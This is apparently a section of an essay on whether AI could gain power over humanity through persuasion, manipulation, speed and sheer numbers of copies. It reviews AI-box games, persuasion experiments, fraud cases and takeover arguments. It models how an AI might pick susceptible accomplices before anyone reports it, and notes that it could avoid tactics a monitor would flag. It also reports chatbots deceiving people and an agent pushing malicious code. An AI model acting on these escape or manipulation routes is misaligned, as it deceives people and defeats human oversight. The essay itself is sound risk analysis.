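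Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation covers all four grades. According to *Superintelligence 8*, its uses include getting people to do whatever the system wants. Bostrom defines a superpower so demandingly that a system with this one could out-persuade every government, church and advertiser combined. The dispute is over whether anything could be that persuasive.

### Frauds, cults and demagogues

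Ordinary human skill is sometimes enough to make people ruin themselves. Bernard Madoff ran an investment fraud for decades. When it collapsed in 2008, his clients believed they had about $65 billion between them, most of which had never existed. People tend to defer to authority, and Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange; they tend to want what is scarce, and he turned some investors away; they tend to copy each other, and his clients recommended him to their friends. The forum post *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* starts from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence, which include these three tendencies.

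A program has no authority of its own, but it could impersonate someone who does. In about 70 reported cases up to 2004, someone posing as a police officer telephoned an American restaurant or shop and got a manager to strip-search or otherwise abuse an employee. The caller had no real power over the managers and used only his voice. Nobody knows how many managers hung up, so these cases are evidence that the trick can work, but not of how often.

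Cults sometimes achieve lasting obedience. More than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at his settlement in Guyana in 1978, most of them from poison he had told them to take. Persuasion was only part of the cause, because the settlement was remote and had armed guards, and about a third of the dead were children. But most people resist cults. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended Unification Church workshops in London, and reported in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that roughly nine in ten never joined. Most of those who did left within two years.

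Demagogues depend heavily on people who already agree with them. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been low. This is only partly reassuring, since a demagogue can take power without changing many minds if he gets people who share his views to act together.

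The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system would need to be only a little more persuasive than human cult leaders. It points out that a god who answers prayers is easier to believe in, and that a system could target children if adults proved too difficult. It also cites "AI psychosis", a popular name for cases where people develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Some of these people have wrecked their lives for nothing more than a feeling of importance.

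These cases are evidence that today's systems can seriously harm some people's judgment. Getting those people to carry out a plan is harder, because someone with delusions is an unreliable accomplice, and relatives or colleagues may notice that something is wrong.

### The AI-box games

People who propose keeping a dangerous AI system in a sealed computer often say they could simply refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky began testing this in 2002 with a role-play. He played the AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they exchanged typed messages in private for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him a small sum. The gatekeepers in the first two games, played for $10 and $20, both released the AI.

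He then wrote down rules for future games. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic and flat refusal, but has to keep talking. The AI player may not offer real money, make real threats or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree, so outsiders can't tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds.

Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. The gatekeeper in the first game said afterwards that he had not cared about the money and had mainly wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real reason to win.

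High stakes also distort the game. A gatekeeper who has bet money on the result has a reason to refuse even if he is convinced that, within the story, he should release the AI. A real guard would have no such bet but far more to fear from a mistake.

Another player, Tuxedage, had three wins and three losses. In two of the losses, the gatekeepers paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 if they had released the AI. One of these gatekeepers, Alexei, had given Tuxedage a 2 percent chance of winning. Alexei held out, helped by a rule change that let him decide the facts of the story, but said he nearly lost a couple of times. He concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to judge whether one exists. Tuxedage wasn't sure whether his wins came from skill or luck.

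Together, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage won six of their eleven games. This isn't a general success rate for persuasion, because the gatekeepers volunteered and many were already interested in AI risk. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers also had little to lose by releasing an imaginary AI, at least when only $10 was at stake. The games are a good reply to anyone who feels certain that no words could change their mind, but they are weak evidence about a guard who believes that real lives depend on refusing.

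### Dogs, cats and emus

Barak and Edelman are sceptical that greater intelligence helps much with social manipulation. They point out that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows that it soon stops helping.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar argument in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). One of his examples, which the blog Global Nerdy quotes, is the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was almost completely paralysed, so even if he knew a great deal about cats, he could do nothing if the cat refused. Even Einstein, who could have picked the cat up, would have had trouble.

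MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that Hawking could have hired someone over the internet to catch the cat. More importantly, people act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, which makes them easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail through text alone. Unlike a dog, a person can understand an offer of two bones tomorrow for one today, and can also believe a lie about events on another continent.

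That is a strong objection to the comparison with cats and dogs, but language also protects people. People can warn each other, look up a stranger's record and remember a broken promise they heard about from someone else. The child with the toy is a closer comparison, because children understand offers. Parents often get the toy by offering a swap, but they could also take it by force, and that affects how the child bargains.

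Cegłowski's third animal example is the Australian army's failure to wipe out emus in the 1930s, when the birds outmanoeuvred armed soldiers. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, as when people went from fighting rats with clubs and cats to using traps, poison and birth control. These methods are better, but they haven't eliminated rats. The owners of an AI system might also shut it down after its first failure, which rats can't do to people.

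### Vigilance and loyalty

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they seem. He reasons that if listeners had usually lost by believing others, they would have evolved to stop listening, so communication could last only if people could filter what they heard. He argues that they compare a message with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart, and usually reject claims they can't check properly.

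Attempts at brainwashing suggest that there are limits to how far people can be manipulated. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors held thousands of American prisoners, controlled their food and news, and lectured them for months. Only 21 of them refused to go home afterwards.

Mercier also notes that people often hold strange beliefs without acting on them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. Polls suggested that millions of Americans believed it, but most of them did nothing, and some left the restaurant bad reviews online. Only one man took a serious personal risk because of the rumour. He went there with a rifle to free the children, fired it inside and found no children.

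Vigilance towards sources relies largely on a speaker's record, and a patient deceiver can build a good one. Madoff's clients received steady returns for years, so trusting him seemed sensible. An AI system that gave its users good advice for two years could earn the same kind of trust and then use it to deceive them once.

Elections provide better measurements of how hard it is to change people's minds. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that advertising and contact, such as visits, calls and letters, have no effect on average on whom people vote for in general elections. People with strong loyalties can therefore be hard to persuade even when the action asked of them is as easy as switching a vote.

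The same analysis found that campaigns did affect voters in primaries and referendums, where people can't simply follow their party. Campaigning long before a general election also had effects, but they faded. A manipulator may therefore have more success with obscure questions on which the target has no firm opinion, such as which security settings a technician should choose.

Campaign contact is usually brief and scripted, so these results don't set a limit on what a skilled persuader could do. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that a ten-minute conversation in which canvassers listened to voters and asked about their experiences reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The conversation changed an attitude but didn't make anyone act against their own interest.

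### Choosing the most susceptible

An average effect of zero can hide rare successes. A leaflet that won over one voter in 10,000 and didn't affect the rest would change the vote by 0.01 percentage points, far too little for such experiments to detect. That success rate would be useless to a candidate, but it could be enough for a manipulator who needs only a few helpers.

If a manipulator contacts N people, and each independently complies with probability p, the chance that at least one complies is

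1 − (1 − p)^N.

If only one person in 100,000 would comply, a system that contacted a million people would find ten on average, and would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding nobody. Email fraudsters already work like this. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that they tell absurd stories about Nigerian fortunes because only the most gullible people reply, which saves the fraudsters from wasting time on anyone else.

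A search like this is hard to keep secret. Suppose that each person either complies with probability p, reports the attempt with probability r, or ignores it. If the manipulator contacts people one at a time, the chance that somebody complies before anybody reports is

p / (p + r).

If one person in 100,000 complies with an AI system's request and one in 1,000 reports it, the chance that someone complies before anyone reports it is only about 1 percent. Fraudsters can carry on after a report because the police rarely catch them, but a system may not be able to carry on if its owners can switch it off. To do better, it would have to pick its targets well. If it could find people who were as likely to comply as to report, its chance would rise to 50 percent. Skill at judging people from their messages and purchases could therefore matter more than eloquence.

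The target must also have something the manipulator wants. Most of the million people in the example have no access to a laboratory or a weapon. If only 50 have access, and each has a 1 percent chance of complying, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent. If the action requires two particular people to agree independently, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. But if those two people trust each other, the first to comply might help persuade the second, so requiring both would give less protection than that figure implies.

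### Unreliable accomplices

A plotter who can't act directly must not only find accomplices but also rely on what they do and report. Adam Elkus makes this argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), where he compares AI takeover stories with Vladimir Putin's plan to invade Ukraine. Putin needed to know who would fight and who would collaborate, but he planned largely alone, and nobody around him could contradict him. Informants, spies and senior officers each told the next person up what that person wanted to hear. The plan failed even though Putin had far more power than a newly built AI system would have.

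Elkus also points out that people cheat machines. Uber and Lyft drivers have coordinated to trick the companies' software into raising prices, and much of the internet's traffic comes from fake users. An AI system that tried to manipulate people online would meet swindlers trying to manipulate it, some with their own AI tools.

His other main example, that American public health agencies failed spectacularly to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, is less convincing. In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2020, 85 percent of American adults said they wore a mask in shops all or most of the time. Many shops and states required masks, so persuasion doesn't explain all of this, but the result was not a spectacular failure. A plotter also doesn't need the whole public to cooperate.

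Elkus accepts that none of this decisively refutes the takeover stories. Unreliable helpers are most dangerous to a plan that needs many of them. If a plan needs 20 accomplices and each independently has a 95 percent chance of doing the job and keeping quiet, the plan has a 36 percent chance of succeeding. A plotter can reduce the risk of betrayal by telling helpers nothing about the plan, or by paying strangers for tasks that look innocent, but these helpers can still do the work badly or lie about having done it.

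### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They think people are already close to the limit of this ability, as they are in forecasting. They consider this important for safety because AI systems would be much easier to control if superhuman persuasion were impossible.

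They object to how researchers have tested AI systems for dangerous persuasion. In one study, some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI system, while others gave participants the chance to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any manipulation. Such tests measure opinions and small donations, so even a high score would be weak evidence that a system could get a guard to betray an employer. Better tests are hard to run because no ethics committee would let researchers talk people into ruining their own lives.

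The prediction depends on what counts as acting against one's own interest. Madoff's clients thought they were getting richer. If investing with him counts, the prediction covers fraud, where a machine that can research each victim and imitate familiar voices may well have an advantage. The prediction is much more plausible if it covers only people who know they are acting against their own interest, but then it leaves out most of the ways manipulators succeed.

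Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they don't know how much to allow for people's limited patience. Patience could be one of AI's main advantages. A human fraudster can keep up only so many false friendships, while an AI system could maintain a million for years. Even if each copy were no more persuasive than a good human fraudster, the system as a whole could find far more victims. So even if the prediction is correct about skill, that could do little to protect people from large-scale manipulation.

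### Second opinions

The AI-box rules forbid the gatekeeper from consulting friends. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account by an AI player who lost, says he would often tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible but that he wanted to think about it overnight and discuss it with other people. This would be a sensible rule for any guard, because a misleading argument can become less convincing with time.

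Experiments on obedience suggest that other people's example can strongly affect whether someone obeys. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 65 percent went on to the strongest shock. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. When two actors posing as volunteers refused to continue, 10 percent of the real volunteers gave the strongest shock.

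But a manipulator can also fake the second opinion. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret payment and suspected it was fraudulent. A video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues removed his doubts, and he transferred about $25 million. The fraudsters had generated everyone else on the call with AI. He would probably have discovered the fraud if he had called a colleague on a number he already had.

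People could also ask another AI system to check a suspicious message. It could recognize known tricks, look up the sender and stay alert when the person is tired. But it would protect them only if the manipulator could not deceive it and it was not working with the manipulator. Both conditions might fail if the manipulator was a copy of the same system.

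## Experiments on persuasion by AI

Most experiments on persuasion by AI measure only whether a conversation changes someone's opinion, though a few also measure whether people sign a petition or give up a small sum of money. Opinions and small actions are the easiest things to influence, so the results are better evidence of AI's skill at persuasion than of how much it could persuade anyone to do.

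The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people, and published their plans before collecting the data.

### AI against expert persuaders

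In the first three experiments, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and then rated their agreement again. A program randomly assigned each volunteer to a persuader, which was either a leading AI model or a person, or to an AI model that chatted about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the volunteers whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuader's effect is how much further opinions moved after a discussion of the proposal than after the unrelated chat.

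The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters. The tournament winners came from the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks to change strangers' minds. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters picked the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

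| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead is calculated using only the AI models in the coaching experiment, which did slightly better than average. Against those same models, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points in their first experiment.

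The highest estimate for any one person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while AI averaged 13.9. AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures, but the ratio is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for the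 canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. AI's lead of 14.7 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Better arguments or more of them

The human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply as long as AI's would have taken more than eight minutes to write, though most people could read it in a little over a minute. Typing limited how much the debaters could say, much as the capacity of a communication channel limits a controller.

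Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by bringing back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards their messages were 19 percent longer and contained more facts, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

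The other method was to make some of the AI persuaders write replies of about the debaters' length at about the debaters' speed. These AI persuaders averaged 55 words every 92 seconds, and their lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The researchers think AI usually wins because it delivers more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much they changed opinions. When the researchers limited AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

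But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a new total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Its conversations were also slightly longer, and it wrote about 350 words in each, compared with 280 for the coached debaters. If anything, the debaters' claims were individually more persuasive. So these experiments give no sign that AI had more insight into what persuades people than the best human debaters did.

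Even when slowed down, the AI had about twice the effect of the random online workers, although some of that may be because the workers wrote less than the debaters. Few people can argue as well as a coached debating champion, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model that can.

How much the extra output helps depends on the setting. The researchers limited length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more. They also disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared paragraphs would lose less time. A person can speak 294 words in about two minutes, so AI's lead might be smaller in speech, but these experiments used only text.

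The result supports the headroom premise by showing that written persuasion can exceed the best human performance, at least when people have to type everything themselves. It supports the rivals premise less, because a campaigner who has to answer a persuasive AI can have another AI write the replies, which would remove the difference in output.

### Model size, training and personal information

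If greater general ability made models much more persuasive, larger models should persuade people much more effectively than small ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

The researchers found that using ten times as much computation to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Chess search has the same kind of diminishing return. If the trend continued, an extra ten points would take about two million times as much computation. The trend was clearest among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, and size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained by their own methods.

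Training methods mattered more than computation. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect to gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change someone's mind, and used it to choose each message. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, as high as that of the older GPT-4o. Persuasive skill may therefore spread quickly to people with modest resources, which would make misuse easier but also make it harder for one system to monopolize the skill.

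Psychological techniques did surprisingly little to make AI more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to listen and ask about personal experience as some successful canvassers do, were less effective than the basic instruction. In the contest with human experts, people who relied on stories or careful listening also did no better than those who relied on facts.

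Tailoring the message to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one. This counts against the idea that an AI system would gain great power over people by finding what each person is most easily swayed by. But the models were given only each person's opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine facts such as age and party. A system with access to years of someone's private messages would have far more information.

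The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The second figure is larger partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

### Accuracy

Models usually became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the claims were mostly accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

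The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones and starts adding false ones.

However, the falsehoods didn't make the persuaders less effective either. In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants could hardly tell when a partner gave them false information. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their impression that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also made people feel just as well informed as accurate ones did.

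This is some evidence against Mercier's view that people usually reject claims they can't check. His best reply is that a mistaken opinion about a national policy does almost no harm to the person who holds it, so people have little reason to be careful. They might well be more suspicious of a stranger who wanted their savings. The experiments also ended within minutes, before anyone had much chance to look things up or ask a friend.

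### How long the effects last

In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from those experiments rated the same policies. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers had not planned this follow-up when they registered the experiments, but it covers a longer period than earlier studies of AI conversations.

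The effect on gifts was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the donation experiment, when participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Those who had talked to AI gave about as much as those who had talked to a canvasser, and neither conversation had a measurable effect.

The effect on people's opinions seems to fade mostly early on. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. About a seventh of the effect remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have if it had kept fading at the first month's rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change in opinion lasts.

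In smaller studies on other subjects, the effects did not fade over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued with about 50 people about moral judgments. On an index where zero means no change, the average was 0.09 right after the conversation and 0.16 two weeks later, compared with −0.02 and 0.03 for a neutral chatbot. With so few people, the later difference was barely distinguishable from chance. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), 400 people took part in a study of conversations meant to make them more aware that they might be wrong. They rated their own humility as highly after 14 days as immediately afterwards. But those conversations helped people reflect, and nobody argued the other side, whereas people who want to win an election or keep a population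 obedient face opponents who keep talking after the conversation ends.

An AI system that talks to someone every day may not need each conversation to have a lasting effect, but researchers have hardly begun to study repeated persuasion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged true and false information with an AI chatbot's help. The chatbot kept correcting their mistakes, and its influence may have grown, but their accuracy on new items without its help steadily declined. The decline could come from relying on the chatbot or from something else, such as waning interest. If reliance is the cause, the decline may matter more than any single change of opinion, because people who judge worse by themselves have more reason to ask the chatbot next time.

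### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's mind and getting them to act may require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked to AI models that tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

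The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model choose among all the techniques. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative. Still, a model that is better than others at changing opinions is not reliably better at getting people to act.

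The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the signatures they produced came mainly from people who already supported it. So AI largely got people to do something they already approved of. That can still be politically powerful, as it was for demagogues who united people with the same views, but it is very different from getting people to act against their own interests.

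AI was less successful at persuading people to do a tedious task. Participants could raise money for the organization behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to AI about the petition clicked only 2.3 more times on average. Excluding one petition, about child poverty, made even this difference too small to distinguish from chance.

These experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest, because they don't count a voluntary gift as acting against one's interest. That AI outperformed the canvassers weakens the broader idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion. It doesn't show that AI would keep this advantage if the listener had a lot to lose.

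All these participants had also agreed to talk and were paid for it. Outside an experiment, most people would probably not spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that for mass persuasion, getting people's attention may matter more than arguing well. They also compared AI only with strangers, whereas a friend, a doctor or a commanding officer starts with trust that a new program lacks.

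*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a conflict of interest by giving the model a hidden goal. The researchers ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. In the finance experiments, the model secretly promoted either a safe investment fund or a risky one, whichever the researchers had picked. Participants then decided whether to invest a bonus of about a dollar in the mix of funds they had chosen. Other participants read cards that favoured one of the funds instead of talking to the AI.

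People who had talked to the model were more likely to change their choice of funds and to invest their bonus. But when they could give up part of a bonus for a political cause or a food supplement, the researchers detected no advantage for the model over the cards. The finance result involved very little money, and neither fund was clearly a bad choice. Because the comparison was with cards, a human salesperson might have done just as well.

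Manipulative tactics brought little benefit. In the political experiments, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30 percent of its messages when the researchers told it to, and in 9 percent when they gave it only the hidden goal. It was about equally successful in both cases. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, perhaps because the model used them when the listener was already resisting. An AI system may therefore influence people effectively without using the tactics that a monitoring program would look for.

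### Fraud and costly decisions

Fraud is the best place to look for costly actions, because victims lose real money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines "romance-baiting", in which criminals spend weeks or months befriending people online, then persuade them to put money into fake investments. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

In one experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged messages for a week with two partners, a trained member of university staff and an AI system posing as a person. The volunteers thought both were human. By the end they trusted the AI more. On the seventh day each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 percent did so for the AI, compared with 18 percent for the human.

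That is a difference of about six people. The two partners recommended different apps, for different reasons, which might explain part of it. The staff had only six hours of training, whereas professional fraudsters have months of practice. The volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial doesn't show whether an AI could have started the friendships without that agreement. Installing an app for a friend is a small favor, though installing a malicious one could be the first step in an expensive fraud.

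The same researchers interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of the gangs, most of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with targets and built their trust. Nearly all of this work was writing scripted text, which AI could do. All 34 people asked about AI said they had used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish messages and draft replies. But the gangs left the final step, getting the money, to their most experienced people. They had not automated the whole process, partly because forced labour was cheaper than AI.

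The gangs have the strongest financial reason to use superhuman persuasion, but they don't yet trust AI with the most important step. This is some evidence that current models aren't yet superhuman at getting people to harm themselves. The evidence is limited because the interviews ended in 2025 and the gangs' choice also reflects costs, habit and the need to run fake websites and launder money. The gangs may also not have known how to use the models well.

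Some chatbot users have been seriously harmed without any fraudster being involved. In 2025 Reuters reported on a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been impaired since a stroke. A chatbot run by Meta flirted with him, assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. His family begged him not to go, but he set out anyway, fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries. His death shows that a chatbot can draw a vulnerable person into a dangerous action over the objections of people he trusts. The case is weak evidence of how often that happens, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and journalists report the worst outcomes.

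People whose job includes checking what strangers send them may be harder to persuade. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test in which an AI agent pressed the maintainer of a piece of public software to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

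## Speed, numbers and technical skill as routes to power

A large enough group of AI systems might overpower people without foreseeing the distant future or persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagines systems that are each only about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, but that far outnumber the staff of any company or army. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet.

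Karnofsky assumes that the systems would work together to try to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of why they would do this to other essays and asks only whether they would win.

### Counting the copies

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough machines to run many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

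10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. Alternatively, it could run 300 million copies for one year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

Both inputs are guesses, and an error in either changes the result by the same factor. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million copies.

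José Luis Ricón objects in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022) that this method ignores memory. To run a model quickly, a computer has to keep all the model's weights, the numbers set by training, in fast memory. OpenAI reportedly trained its GPT-3 model on 1,024 processors with up to 32 gigabytes of memory each. Ricón calculates that those processors could do enough arithmetic for about 125,000 copies but could hold only about 90 in memory, because one copy's weights take up 350 gigabytes. He allows that better methods might raise the second number a hundredfold.

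Ricón's figure of 90 undercounts the workers, because one copy of the weights can handle many conversations at once. A maximum-length GPT-3 conversation needs roughly 10 gigabytes of its own memory. If the processors worked in groups of 32, each group could hold the weights and nearly 70 conversations, for a total of more than 2,000 conversations across all the groups. The memory limit would then reduce the estimate to about a sixtieth of the one based on arithmetic. The same reduction would lower Karnofsky's 300 million copies to about 5 million, though nobody knows how much memory such a system would need.

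In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei expects millions of copies of an AI model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Five million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

### What speed and memory provide

Ricón doesn't think the number of copies matters much. He wants to know whether AI would be dangerous even without the abilities that many readers find hard to believe, so he assumes that a system can't manipulate people better than the best human con artist, build molecular machines beyond what biology can do, or improve itself very far. The system still has speed, an excellent memory and superior planning.

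Ricón imagines a version of Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, remember everything they need and think 100 times faster than normal. Real companies lose much of their time to meetings, hiring and office politics, and no single employee can remember all of a large company's code. He thinks a company without these problems could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

This example still relies on the headroom premise, because Ricón assumes the system plans better than people do. He also thinks it would need human helpers or many general-purpose robots, and he doubts it could design good robots without trial and error. Finding helpers may be easier, because a system with money could hire people for ordinary jobs, and they wouldn't need to know who their employer was or what the work was for.

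Thinking faster speeds up a project only to the extent that thinking is what takes the time. If w is the share of a project that people now spend waiting for the outside world, and a system thinks s times faster than they do, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

With s = 100, a project that spends half its time waiting goes only about twice as fast. One that spends 10 percent of its time waiting goes about 9 times as fast, and one that spends 1 percent goes about 50 times as fast. A system that is good at writing software may therefore gain far more from its speed than one that has to grow cells or build factories.

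### What intelligence can't replace

Amodei approaches the same problem through economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good if it has run out of planes. He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much each task would benefit from more intelligence and what else would then be in short supply. The table lists his five limiting factors, and its last column shows what might ease each one.

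| Limiting factor | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days to grow | More laboratories, if the experiments don't depend on each other |
| Need for data | Physicists have too little data to choose between theories of particles | Money and time to build better instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three orbiting bodies far ahead in general | Very little, though a planner may be able to avoid the problem |
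| Constraints from humans | The law requires trials of new medicines | Changing the law, or breaking it |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Adding laboratories speeds up some kinds of research much more than others. Suppose that a new technology requires 100 experiments, each lasting a month. If none depends on the results of another, 100 laboratories can finish them all in a month. If each experiment depends on the one before, they take more than eight years, however many laboratories there are. A more intelligent researcher might need only 20 of the experiments, but those would still take 20 months.

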